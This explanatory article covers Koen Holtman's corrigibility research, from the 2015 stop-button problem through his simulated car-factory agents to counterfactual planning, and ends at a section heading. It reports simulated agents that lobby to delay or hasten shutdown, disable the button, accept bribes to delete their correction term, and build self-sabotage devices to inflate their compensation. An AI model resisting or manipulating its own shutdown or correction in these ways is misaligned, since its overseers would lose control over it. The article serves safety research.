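# Koen Holtman's work on corrigibility: utility preservation and counterfactual planning

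## The stop-button problem as it stood in 2015

Corrigibility is the safety property of an artificial agent that does not resist when authorized people try to stop it or change its goals, though some writers use the word for a broader attitude of deference. Researchers usually study corrigibility through a toy problem in which an agent has a stop button and the designer looks for a goal that gives the agent no reason either to prevent the button from being pressed or to get it pressed. Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in the Netherlands, has published designs for such an agent since 2019. According to the Center for Data Innovation, he has worked as a systems architect in industrial research and has a doctorate in software design from Eindhoven University of Technology. His designs start from one that four other researchers published in 2015 and themselves found inadequate.

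### Why an agent with a goal resists the button

A utility-maximizing agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events, and a model of the world, which gives the probability of each course of events after each available action. For each action, the agent multiplies the numbers by their probabilities and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. In many models, the utility is itself a sum of the scores a reward function gives to each time step, with later scores counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

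An agent that maximises utility tends to protect its own survival even if its utility function doesn't mention survival. Steve Omohundro gave what became the standard argument for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings the following year. His favourite example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning games of chess. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so every future in which it is unplugged scores very low, and the robot will choose actions that keep it plugged in.

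The same argument applies to a change of goal, where it matters most for corrigibility. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, pointed out that the chess robot would resist a proposal to add checkers to its utility function, because it would then play less chess. The robot can only judge the proposal by its current utility function, which gives no value to playing checkers. Holtman uses the term "utility preservation" for an agent's tendency to protect its own goal.

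In a 2008 talk, later posted as a transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), Omohundro listed three exceptions to the drive to preserve a utility function: the function refers to its own stored value, it is so large that deleting unused parts saves resources, or changing it makes a threat of retaliation credible to an opponent. He thought all three were odd cases. He also doubted that barriers would help much, because a capable system would treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. But he described the drives as tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for a designer to try to counteract them.

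### Five requirements

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned the worry into a mathematical problem. They used the button as a small model of correction in general, not as a proposal for real machines. They noted that a simple program will shut down on command. The difficulty begins with an agent capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or persuading the programmers not to use it.

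Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent, having seen which, takes a final action. The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N describes the normal task and may contain mistakes; U_S rewards shutting down. The job is to combine them into a single function U that meets at least five requirements, or desiderata:

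1. If someone presses the button, shutting down is the agent's best option.
2. The agent gains nothing by preventing a press.
3. The agent gains nothing by pressing the button itself or by getting someone else to press it.
4. When the agent builds sub-agents (further autonomous systems that help with its task) or successors, it has reason to build only ones that also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues U_N.

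Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive its programmers or block the button, and they rejected the idea of adding penalties for such behavior to U_N. With the penalties, the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that fall outside the written definition of deception. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a refrigerating element next to the heating coil.

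The simplest combination is to use U_N until someone presses the button and U_S afterwards. Whether this works depends on how large the reward for shutting down is. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the probability of a press is one half, and the agent can give up 1 unit of work to cut that probability to one tenth. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5 and interfering has 8.1, so the agent interferes. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent will instead give up work to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general form. The second is arguably worse, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

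With a shutdown reward of exactly 10, the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. But the right reward changes with the agent's prospects, so a number the designer fixes in advance may not stay right. If the agent wins a lottery, it can expect more from continuing to run and has a reason to prevent shutdown. After a run of bad luck, it has a reason to get itself switched off.

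### Armstrong's indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This adds only a slight difficulty for a very intelligent AI, which must also gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that its expected utility is the same whether or not the explosion happens.

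People had occasionally suggested a cruder remedy, making the AI believe that nobody would ever push the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objected that "nobody will ever push the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that planting false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. He changed the agent's values instead. In his set-up, the button sends a signal down a wire, where a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designer resets the utility function so that worlds in which the signal gets through count for as much as worlds in which it does not. The chance of a block can be tiny, so the button works in practice. The agent then behaves as if the signal could never get through, but its beliefs remain accurate.

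The 2015 paper extends this from shutdown to any change of goal. When the agent switches from a utility function u to a new one v, its utility becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

plus constants left over from earlier switches. E stands for an expected value and the vertical bar for "given that"; u→v is the event that the switch goes through, and u→u the event that something blocks it. So the designer deducts what the agent expects to earn under the new goal and adds what it would have expected to earn under the old one. Say the chess robot expects 50 points from a future of chess and 20 from a future of checkers. On switching, it gets its checkers score, minus 20, plus 50. Its expectation is 50 either way, and it has no reason to fight the change or to hurry it along. Once the change has happened the 20 and the 50 are fixed numbers, and the robot can only add to its total by playing good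 checkers. Armstrong proved that such an agent maximizes u and nothing else before the switch, and v and nothing else after it.

He acknowledged that before its values are switched, an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may come to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now, because indifference requires this. The agent also does not protect the button, and may take it apart if it needs raw materials.

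### The 2015 correction term

Soares and colleagues put a variant of this idea into their three-step model. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N. If somebody does, it is U_S plus a correction term f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The part before the minus sign is a bonus equal to what the agent could have expected from normal work after action a, given that nobody presses the button. This removes the reason to prevent a press. The part after the minus sign is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to get from shutting down, which removes the reason to cause a press. If normal work after some action is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, then f is 7, and a press leaves the agent with 3 + 7 = 10, the same as without a press.

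Some of the desiderata follow directly. By the time the button is pressed, the action a has already been taken, so f(a) is a constant and does not affect which final action is best. The agent therefore maximizes U_S by shutting down. Before the press, the expected utility of any action a is E[U_N | no press; a] in both the press and no-press branches, so the agent will not sacrifice normal utility just to change the probability of a press. It acts exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and is certain the button will not be pressed. This also meets the fifth requirement, on a suitable reading.

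The fourth fails outright. Suppose the agent is about to write the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines obey the stop button, which takes slightly more time, or leave that feature out. In normal work, the software is worth 9.99 with the feature and 10 without it. If the machines keep running after a press, U_S gives a score of −1,000. This penalty has no effect, because f subtracts the expected value of U_S, here −1,000, which cancels the penalty. The agent therefore compares only 10 with 9.99 and leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however little time the agent saves and however large the penalty is.

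It is less clear how widely the result applies. They wrote that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, but in his paper of the same year, Armstrong listed sub-agents without the value-updating part among the open problems for his approach. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) later traced part of the trouble to the 2015 model of the agent. That model keeps the utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing can damage it, so an agent in the model has no reason to spend resources protecting any of its goals, including the shutdown goal.

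### The coin and the arm

The correction term has another defect, which comes from the condition "given that nobody presses". This defect undoes what the formula seemed to achieve for the second and third desiderata.

Soares and colleagues illustrated it with a coin toss. U_N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the stop button if the coin lands tails. Watching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The bonus in f is calculated on the condition that the button is not pressed, which makes heads certain, so the bonus is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the correction term gives the agent that 10. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 whichever way the coin lands, instead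 of an expected 5.

The coin is still fair. The agent has only arranged for every bad outcome to fall into the branch where it receives compensation, and the compensation is pegged to the good outcomes. The trick works just as well when the good outcome is very improbable, so such an agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the luckiest cases. The agent also has a reason to remove an existing arm that would press the button on heads, and to change the programmers if they are inclined to press it whenever the agent gets what it regards as very good news.

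Soares and colleagues saw a similarity to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would be evidence for and which the philosopher David Lewis had criticized as a policy of "managing the news". They thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the fault, since it works out what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than what one could infer from learning that nobody had. They left the idea for later work.

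Holtman rebuilt the example in a simulator. His agent runs a car factory that normally makes ten petrol cars in each time step and is supposed to switch to electric cars after people press a button. At one point the agent may build the arm, free of charge, and gamble. If it wins, it makes 20 cars in that step; if it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. With the 2015 correction term, the agent gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, down to 0.3, where gambling yields an average of six cars instead of a certain ten. An agent without any correction term was more cautious. It declined at 0.6 and below and accepted only at 0.7, because it took into account that an early press would end production of the more profitable petrol cars.

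The simulator also exposed a fault that the coin example does not show. To compute what normal work is worth given that nobody presses the button, the agent has to divide by the probability that nobody presses it. Holtman's agent has perfect foresight, so one step before a press it knows the press is coming, the probability is zero, and the result is undefined. When Holtman had the simulator use zero for the undefined value, the agent went back to diverting production into lobbying people to press the button later. No other constant would have restored the balance either. An agent with ordinary uncertainty would seldom meet a probability of exactly zero, so the objection applies most strongly to agents as well informed as Holtman's. Armstrong's random event on the wire keeps the probability above zero, and he had warned that removing the event might interfere with the AI's computation of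 counterfactuals.

Holtman also tried deleting the two "given that" conditions from the formula, which helped only in part. The agent left people alone as long as its lobbying had little effect, but once a single lobbying action could move the button press by a full time step, it began to lobby for an *earlier* press. The altered formula scores the action just before the press twice, once under each reward function. Nine petrol cars built in that step count for 2 each under the normal reward function and −2 each under the shutdown one, and the difference, 18 − (−18), gives the agent a bonus of 36. Later rewards count for less, so the agent tries to get the bonus soon.

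### Wide open, but not impossible

Soares and colleagues described the problem as "wide-open" and wrote that a corrigible solution "does not yet exist". They proved that the particular functions they examined fail, but offered only a hedged conjecture about the whole family, writing that "it seems possible that no simple combination" of U_N and U_S would work. The paper does not prove that corrigibility is impossible, for utility maximizers or for anything else.

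They thought the sub-agent failure would be harder to repair than the coin-and-arm one, since compensating for lost shutdown value is central to the balancing method. They also suspected that the desiderata conflict. An agent that only maximizes U_N before the button is pressed will not devote any resources to keeping its machinery stoppable, and if designers want it to, they have to specify how much. Telling it to stay stoppable "at all costs" would not solve the problem, because the agent might then pour its resources into repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

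The model also takes U_S as given, which leaves open what shutting down means. For a program on one computer, it might mean saving the program's state and cutting the power. Shutdown is harder to define for an agent halfway through putting up a building. Halting every crane at once could endanger the people nearby, while taking down what it has built would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues allowed that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization, but they could not say what should replace it.

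In 2025, *Corrigibility Transformation* still found that researchers had made little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. Holtman had already claimed much more progress in his 2019 paper, which keeps the utility maximizer, changes the correction term, and presents an agent that meets all five desiderata and a sixth of his own.

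## 2019: a correction term that makes the agent indifferent to its stop button

### The car factory

Holtman tested his designs on the simulated car factory that he also used for the coin-and-arm example. The factory runs for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars or do nothing. It can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby the people with the button to press it earlier or later. If the agent doesn't lobby them, they press the button at the end of step 6. A parameter called lobbying power sets how many steps each lobbying action advances or delays the press.

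Before the button is pressed, the reward function R_N gives the agent 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Afterward, R_S gives −2 for each petrol car and still 1 for each electric car. The S stands for shutdown, as in the 2015 paper, although here the factory only changes its product. Holtman compares the button press to a law that bans the sale of petrol cars, and the points to profit margins. The agent maximizes its total reward, with each step counting for 0.9 times as much as the one before. It predicts the future perfectly because it runs a copy of the simulator's physics.

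Without a correction term, the agent obeys the stop button once it is pressed but lobbies to delay the press. Each lobbying action means making one fewer petrol car, a loss of 2 points, while each step of delay lets the factory earn 20 points instead of 10. At low lobbying power, the agent can only delay the press for a while. At a power of 1.5 or more, each lobbying action delays the press by more than the one step it takes, so the button is never pressed. At a power of 5, the agent needs to lobby only once every five steps.

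As in the 2015 model, a fixed reward removes the agent's incentive to influence the button press only if the reward is exactly right. With lobbying power at 0.6, the right value is 2 points for an electric car built after the press. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbies to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. Letting people choose the reward when they press the button does not help, because the agent then has a reason to lobby them about the value. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution, which is to have the agent calculate the balancing reward itself when the button is pressed.

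### A correction computed at the press

The corrected agent has a reward function R that changes twice. Until the press, R equals R'_N, which is R_N plus any extra term g that the designer wants to add (for now, g is zero). In the first step after the press, R equals R_S plus a correction term f_c. From then on, it equals R_S alone. The correction term is

f_c = V(R'_N) − V(R_S)

Here V(R'_N) is the total discounted reward that an agent with R'_N as its only reward function could expect from the current state onward. V(R_S) is the same quantity for an agent that has only R_S.

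Suppose someone presses the stop button with two steps left. An R'_N agent would build petrol cars in both steps and earn 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38. An R_S agent would build electric cars and earn 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. The correction is therefore 38 − 19 = 19. The real agent earns 19 by building electric cars and another 19 from the correction, for a total of 38, which is what it would have earned without the press.

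Now go back one step. If the agent builds ten petrol cars, it can expect 20 + 0.9 × 38 = 54.2, whether or not a press follows. If it lobbies, it builds only nine and can expect 52.2. Lobbying in either direction simply loses it a car. In the simulator, the corrected agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman tried:

| Lobbying power | Press without a correction | Press with f_c |
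|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | after step 7 | after step 6 |
| 0.5 | after step 12 | after step 6 |
| 1.0 | after step 25, the last | after step 6 |
| 2.0 | never | after step 6 |
| 5.0 | never | after step 6 |

The formula resembles the 2015 correction term, but it starts from the state just after the press instead of the step before it, and it sets no condition on the button. An agent with only R'_N would keep building petrol cars whether or not the button is pressed, so V(R'_N) has a definite value even when the press was certain. In the coin-and-arm test, the new agent considers only the odds and refuses to gamble when they are against it.

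The agent mostly plans as if nobody will ever press the button, but its calculations include an exact prediction of the press, and in some corner cases that prediction affects what it does. Holtman therefore warns that it is not quite accurate to say the agent believes nobody will press the button.

### The reward function as part of the world

Holtman's model places the agent's goal inside the simulated world, which the 2015 model did not. Each state of the model consists of the reward function currently installed in the agent's computer and everything else. The agent, an accident or an attacker can alter the installed function as they can any other object. When the agent considers a future in which the function has changed, it uses the new function to predict its later behavior and the current one to score the results. This is the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot in mathematical form.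 Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that such an agent has an incentive to keep its reward function equivalent to the current one.

Utility preservation, normally the obstacle to corrigibility, is useful in a corrigible agent because the function that the agent protects includes the response to the button. Holtman checked this by letting the agent rewrite part of its reward function in step 3 while it built the usual ten petrol cars. The agent was indifferent to raising the reward for an electric car before the press from 1 to 1.5, since petrol cars would still earn more reward and its behavior would stay the same, but it would not raise it to 2 or more. It was also indifferent to raising the reward for a petrol car after the press from −2 to 0.5, but it would not raise it to 1 or more, because its successor might then keep building petrol cars.

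The agent protects R_S, even though f_c is supposed to make it indifferent to what it earns under R_S, because the V(R_S) in the correction term is what an agent that faithfully maximized R_S would earn. Suppose the agent replaces R_S with a function that favors petrol cars, and someone presses the stop button with two steps left. Its successor builds petrol cars in both steps. Under the original R_S, these are worth −20 + 0.9 × (−20) = −38, while the original correction term still adds 19. The total is −19, instead of the 38 that the agent would have had by leaving R_S alone. Holtman proved that the agent prefers to keep R_S intact as long as there is some chance of a press, assuming that the altered agent would itself be corrigible.

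### The proof and its three constraints

The general proof concerns a version of the agent that, when several actions are equally good, prefers those that leave its reward function unchanged. The proof needs three constraints.

- C1: In every state, the agent's chosen action preserves its reward function, whether that function is R, R'_N or R_S.
- C2: The reward functions give the same events the same score, whichever of the three is installed in the agent.
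- C3: The rest of the world also behaves in the same way, whichever of the three is installed.

C2 is easy to satisfy, and all of Holtman's reward functions do so. C1 and C3 are mainly assumptions about the world.

The proof works backwards from the period after the press. After the first step following the press, R and R_S are identical, so the agent acts like an R_S agent. In that first step R also includes f_c, but f_c is by then a constant, like the 2015 term, so the agent still acts like an R_S agent. Its expected total at that moment is V(R_S) + V(R'_N) − V(R_S), which equals V(R'_N).

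To analyze the agent's behavior before the button is pressed, Holtman writes out the tree of all possible futures and cuts each branch at the point where someone presses the button. Before the cut, the agent earns rewards from R'_N. The rest of the branch is worth V(R'_N), the same as it would be worth to an R'_N agent. The corrected agent and the R'_N agent are therefore solving the same problem, so they choose the same action.

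So the agent provably acts as an R'_N agent before the press and as an R_S agent after it. This satisfies the first and fifth of the 2015 desiderata. The result holds in a much wider range of worlds than the factory, including worlds with chance events and no final time step. Holtman argues that it also applies to an agent that has to learn how the world works, if the agent's model is consistent enough. He developed the simulator and the proofs together, using each to check the other, and wrote that an independent reimplementation of the simulator would make the result more trustworthy.

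The claim that the agent meets all the desiderata rests partly on arguments outside the proof. If an R'_N agent would have a reason to interfere with the button, the corrected agent has the same reason, because the two act alike. Holtman relies on the button's physical design to deal with this. He also argues that a capable agent will usually want to be able to stop or redirect its sub-agents, since it cannot be sure what it will need them for later. This is plausible for many tasks, but it is a prediction about what will be convenient for the agent. In his 2020 revision of the paper, he also noted that an agent can satisfy every desideratum and still lobby people for other reasons.

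### Making the button expensive to touch

The agent has no reason to disable the button to avoid being stopped, but it has no reason to leave the button alone either. In step 3, Holtman let it press the button itself or disable it permanently, and varied how these actions affected that step's car production. When either action reduced production to 0.99 of the normal amount, the agent left the button alone. When production stayed at 1.00, it was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. At 1.01, a gain of one percent in a single time step was enough to make it interfere, and it was indifferent between pressing the button and disabling it.

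Holtman proposes making interference require substantial resources, which the agent would rather use for cars. He considers silent disabling the more dangerous of the two actions and would make it require the most resources. In his example, a remote operations center regularly sends the agent a message permitting it to keep using R_N, signed with a secret cryptographic key. If the messages stop arriving, the agent treats this as a button press. To disable such a button, it would have to break the encryption or attack the center and steal the key. The agent's incentive to preserve its reward function also applies to the software that checks the messages. R_N could also add a penalty whenever an object enters a safety zone around the agent's computer, although Holtman accepts that the agent might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

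Ordinary security engineering uses measures like these, and they would greatly increase what the agent loses by interfering. That loss has to exceed anything the agent could gain, but the proof does not guarantee that it will. Holtman notes that a clever attacker might create conditions in which R_N rewards interference, and he treats such attacks as outside the paper's scope.

### The Weasel and the Cat

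C1 requires a world where the agent can protect its reward function. Holtman invented two animals to show what happens in other worlds. One, the Unstoppable Weasel, gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. The agent can't prevent this, so no design is corrigible in a universe with this Weasel.

The Bribal Cat appears just before step 3 and offers to create petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction term. The agent turned down four cars and accepted six. Its successor, which no longer had a correction term, then lobbied to delay the button press. In some runs with greater lobbying power, the agent foresaw the bribe and lobbied for an earlier press before the Cat arrived, so that its successor would start from a position that scored well under the original reward function.

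Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. The agent now turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A petrol car is worth 2 points, so the penalty had raised the number of cars the agent required by exactly 5,000. A designer can raise that number further with a larger penalty, but a very large one would lead the agent to divert resources into guarding its reward function against remote dangers such as meteorite strikes. The agent would also be easy to blackmail. If someone threatened to alter its reward function unless it handed over two cars, it would comply even if the threat was barely credible.

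He concluded that any proof of corrigibility needs some constraint on what the universe may contain, and that some version of C1 seems unavoidable. He left open how to make an agent fail gracefully after an attack succeeds, but mentioned the possibility of rewarding it for raising the alarm when it expects to lose its reward function.

### Equipment needed after the press

The agent protects R_S but neglects the equipment it will need once R_S applies. Holtman added a process to the factory that disables electric-car production in step 10 unless the agent gives up one car in step 3. The uncorrected agent gave up the car, but the agent with f_c did not. After the button press, it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle until the end.

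The correction term causes this neglect. Broken equipment reduces the reward the agent will actually get under R_S, but it reduces the benchmark V(R_S) by the same amount, so the two losses cancel out and the agent ignores the failing equipment. A change to the reward function reduces the actual reward but not the benchmark, so the agent resists the change.

To repair this, Holtman used the free slot g in R'_N:

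g_c = −10,000 if V(R_S) < τ, and 0 otherwise

τ is a threshold, which he set at 5 in all the simulations, or half of what one step of electric production earns. Before the press, the agent must keep the world in a state from which an R_S agent could still earn at least that much. With g_c in place, the agent gave up the one car in step 3 and was able to build electric cars to the end.

Holtman added a sixth desideratum, that the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators (the devices through which it acts) that it will need for minimally successful shutdown behavior. The correction term also kept the agent from building a second petrol line that ignores stop signals, though it does not rule out every kind of unstoppable sub-agent.

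A penalty this large might give the agent a reason to get the button pressed in order to escape it. Holtman answered that g_c is part of R'_N and so also enters V(R'_N), the compensation the agent receives after a press. He concluded that the penalty gives the agent no reason to care about when the button is pressed, but a critic later disputed this.

### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman found the last fault because he could not complete his proof without C3, the constraint that the world must not react to which reward function is installed. He asked whether an agent could gain by making C3 false, and found that it could. The agent builds a device that reads the reward function in its computer and sabotages electric-car production if that function is R_S. The device never goes off in reality, because the agent has the full function R installed both before and after the button press. But it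 does go off in the calculation of the correction term's benchmark, V(R_S), which is based on an imaginary agent with only R_S installed.

If the press again comes with two steps left and the device would stop electric production completely, the benchmark falls from 19 to 0 and the correction rises from 19 to 38. The real agent still earns 19 from its electric cars, so it now gets 57 with a press, compared with 38 without one. This gives it a reason to cause a press, and to do so soon, because later rewards count for less. In the simulator, the agent interrupted production to build the device and lobbied for an earlier press at every lobbying power tested, from 0.6 to 1.5.

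One defense is to hide the reward function. Holtman describes shielding the computer and placing noise generators outside the shielding, so that no detector could tell R from R_S with any confidence. He found this unsatisfying because an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might build a detector that could never work but that works according to the agent's own world model. The correction term uses that model, so the false belief would be enough to inflate the correction.

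His preferred solution is a revised correction term, f_cT. Like f_c, it is a value for normal work minus a value for work after the stop button is pressed, but both imaginary agents now have the full function R installed in their computers, just like the real agent. A translation rule outside the simulated world makes one of them act on R'_N and the other on R_S. A device that reads the installed function finds R in every case, so there is no difference for it to react to.

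With f_cT, the proof no longer needs C2 or C3. Holtman wrote out the proof for the agent's behavior after the press but omitted the part for before the press, which he described as similar to the earlier proof. The desiderata become harder to interpret because they now compare the real agent with these translated agents instead of with simple R'_N and R_S agents. The remaining constraint is a version of C1, so the agent must still be able to keep its reward function intact, and f_cT does not protect against the Weasel or the Cat.

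## 2020 and 2021: from correction terms to planning in a counterfactual world

### A terminal in place of the button

The 2019 agent changes its goal only once, when someone presses the button. People will probably need to correct a machine's goal more than once, so Holtman replaced the button with an input terminal in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.) Authorized people can use the terminal to send the agent a new reward function as often as they like, to close a loophole, give it a different task or make it switch itself off.

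The agent now has two reward functions, one inside the other. The payload is the function that people last uploaded. The container sits permanently in the agent's computer, reads the payload at each time step and uses it to score that step. If the payload has changed from p to i since the previous step, the container also adds a correction term much like the one from 2019:

V(p) − V(i)

As before, V is the total that an agent could expect from the current state onward, here with p or i as its permanent payload. With the correction term, the agent expects the same total whatever arrives from the terminal. Without it, a clever agent would walk to the terminal and upload a function that gives infinite reward. Like Soares and colleagues, Holtman did not want to rely on penalties for manipulation.

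Holtman proved that the agent always takes the action that an agent with the current payload would take if that payload could never change. He also proved that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal, assuming that the signal, as the agent's computer reads it, affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. He designed another version that has to learn how its world works, unlike the 2019 agent, which had perfect foresight. This version has the same indifference from the moment someone switches it on, even if its predictions are still poor, because the indifference comes from how the agent calculates.

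The agent also accepts bad corrections. If people switch the factory to electric cars and later change their minds, the agent does nothing to stop them and goes back to making petrol cars.

### Bureaucratic blindness

The first property makes the agent wasteful. In one simulation, Holtman gave the agent a single chance to stop production for one step and build equipment that would raise its output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. People upload the electric-car goal after step 6. An agent without the correction term invests only if it can at least break even before the update. The corrected agent invests even when the chance comes in step 6, giving up a step of production for equipment it never uses.

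Like the 2019 agent, this one predicts the update exactly but plans as if it will never come. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that hands out subsidies for solar panels. The staff may know the policy is about to end, and even that it has failed, but they keep approving applications until the last day. Companies do something similar when they tell a project team not to concern itself with cancellation, so that the team spends none of its budget lobbying management to keep the project alive. In both cases, the blindness keeps the people at the top in control.

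The same blindness caused the 2019 agent to neglect its electric-car equipment. The 2020 paper extends the earlier penalty to a set of possible future goals, so that the factory could also switch to making paperclips, for example. The penalty is part of the payload, and people can adjust it through the terminal.

### The second toy world

Neither property guarantees that the agent will leave people alone. Holtman showed this with a second version of the factory. If the agent ignores people's update and keeps building petrol cars, and further uploads have no effect, they conclude that something is broken. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they attack the factory and permanently disable the petrol-car equipment, leaving the electric-car equipment intact. The agent can delay the attack by lobbying, just as it can delay the update.

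The real agent never provokes an attack, because it switches to electric cars as soon as the update arrives. But it still lobbied to delay the update at all five levels of lobbying power that Holtman tried from 0.4 to 0.8. It did not lobby at levels of 0.3 and below or 1.0 and above.

The lobbying comes from V(p), which the agent computes by simulating a future in which an agent that builds petrol cars forever and ignores the terminal takes its place. The people in this future see their update fail, so they attack. The sooner the update comes, the sooner they attack, and the less petrol production the correction term can compensate for. The real agent therefore has a reason to delay the update.

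The same calculation explains the gaps at both ends. After the attack, the virtual agent can only build electric cars, which earn 10 points per step instead of 20. Each lobbying action means building one fewer petrol car, which loses 2 points. At a power of 0.2, the action delays the attack by a fifth of a step. This gains 2 points, but they come later and so count for less. At 1.0 or more, the virtual agent can hold off the attack by lobbying after the update, so it doesn't need to start earlier. In the middle range, lobbying before the update gains more than it loses.

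Holtman found it encouraging that the incentive disappears as the agent gets more powerful. But in this world it disappears only because the people wait three steps before they attack. If they attacked immediately after a failed update, the virtual agent would have no time to lobby afterwards, and a powerful agent would have a strong reason to lobby beforehand.

The agent has both of the proved properties throughout. It is indifferent to the signal from the terminal but cares about an attack on its factory, and here one leads to the other. Armstrong described the underlying weakness in *corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*. His indifferent AI treats a change of goal as equal to a world in which people try to change the goal and fail. People in that world would behave oddly, and might try again, try to shut the AI down or panic.

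### Conditional and counterfactual

In *New paper*, the forum post announcing his 2020 work, Holtman also diagnoses the problem with the 2015 design. Armstrong had described his correction in words as a counterfactual, what the agent would have earned if its goal had not changed. But he wrote it as a conditional expectation, what one should expect the agent to earn after *learning* that its goal has not changed. The 2015 formula is also conditional, which is why it led to the division by zero and the gamble with the coin and the arm.

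One solution, according to the post, is computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator. "Given that X" selects the cases in which X happened, whereas "do X" changes the model so that X happens and leaves alone whatever does not depend on X.

Suppose that in that gamble the coin has landed tails and the arm has pressed the button. The 2015 formula gives the agent a bonus of 10. A counterfactual calculation keeps the coin on tails and removes only the press, so normal work is worth 0 and the agent gains nothing from building the arm. The calculation has to start from the state at the time of the press, as Holtman's correction terms do. If it started before the toss, the bonus would be 5, the expected value of normal work with a fair coin. The agent would still build the arm, because it could expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 with it and only 5 without it.

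Holtman's 2020 paper adopts the 2015 suggestion to use counterfactual reasoning but keeps the correction term. He had been trying since 2019 to draw the method as a diagram, but his best diagram by 2020 described the agent equally well with or without the correction term, so it could not show what made the agent safe.

### Two diagrams

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman dropped the correction term and drew each agent with two diagrams instead of one. He presented the approach to a wider audience in *Counterfactual Planning* (2021), a sequence of five posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

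The diagrams use three kinds of nodes:

- Round nodes stand for things that someone could observe in a world.
- Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions.
- Diamond nodes stand for rewards. Their expected total, with later rewards discounted, is the expected utility of the whole diagram.

An arrow from one node to another shows that the first influences the second, and a label above a node specifies how. The diagram of a game with two dice, for example, has a round node for each die and one for the score, with an arrow from each die to the score. Holtman defines a counterfactual world by copying the diagram and changing part of it, perhaps by giving one die a six on every side. In a diagram with squares and diamonds, the best policy is the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected utility.

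The first diagram shows the learning world, where the agent acts and records what it observes. If the agent is a real machine, this is the real world. A machine learning system uses the record to produce a prediction function, L, which estimates the results of each action. The second diagram shows the planning world, a model inside the agent's computer. It starts from the current state, uses L to project the future and contains the reward nodes. At every time step, the agent builds a new planning world, finds the best policy there and takes that policy's first action in the learning world.

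An ordinary agent's planning world is as accurate a projection of the learning world as the agent can manage. In a counterfactual planner, the designer deliberately makes the planning world different from the learning world. In Holtman's simplest example, the agent runs indefinitely but its planning world ends after N steps, so it never works toward rewards more than N steps away. This difference between the two worlds makes the agent safer, and a single diagram could not show it.

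### The safety-interlock agent

An interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine under certain conditions. Holtman defines an agent with three of them, which works as follows:

1. The agent starts in "go" mode. In this mode, it takes the best action according to its planning world.
2. At each time step, the mode changes to "stop" if someone has pressed the stop button, if the agent has run for more than T_max steps, or if the expected utility of the planning world is above U_max.
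3. In "stop" mode, the agent does nothing, and it never returns to "go". A more advanced version could carry out a prepared shutdown procedure.

The time limit is for cases where the people overseeing the agent can no longer act. The limit on expected utility is meant to stop an agent whose abilities suddenly grow too fast for people to react. Holtman treats expected utility as a measure of power, whether it comes from intelligence, resources or something else.

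Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips per step and predicts that someone is about to press the button. The planning world has no interlocks, so the press changes a signal there but the agent carries on making 10 paperclips per step. Spending a step on barricading the button would mean making 10 fewer paperclips, with no benefit. The best action in the planning world is therefore to keep making paperclips. The real agent takes the same action, and the real button stops it when pressed.

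Holtman calls the missing motive a direct incentive, meaning one that comes from the button's effect on the agent. He considers the obvious objection that the interlocks reduce the agent's long-term reward, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will want to remove them. He replies that this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the paperclip reward function. The agent in the learning world carries out the policy computed for the planning world, which has no interlocks to remove.

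### Ten paperclips or 10^10000

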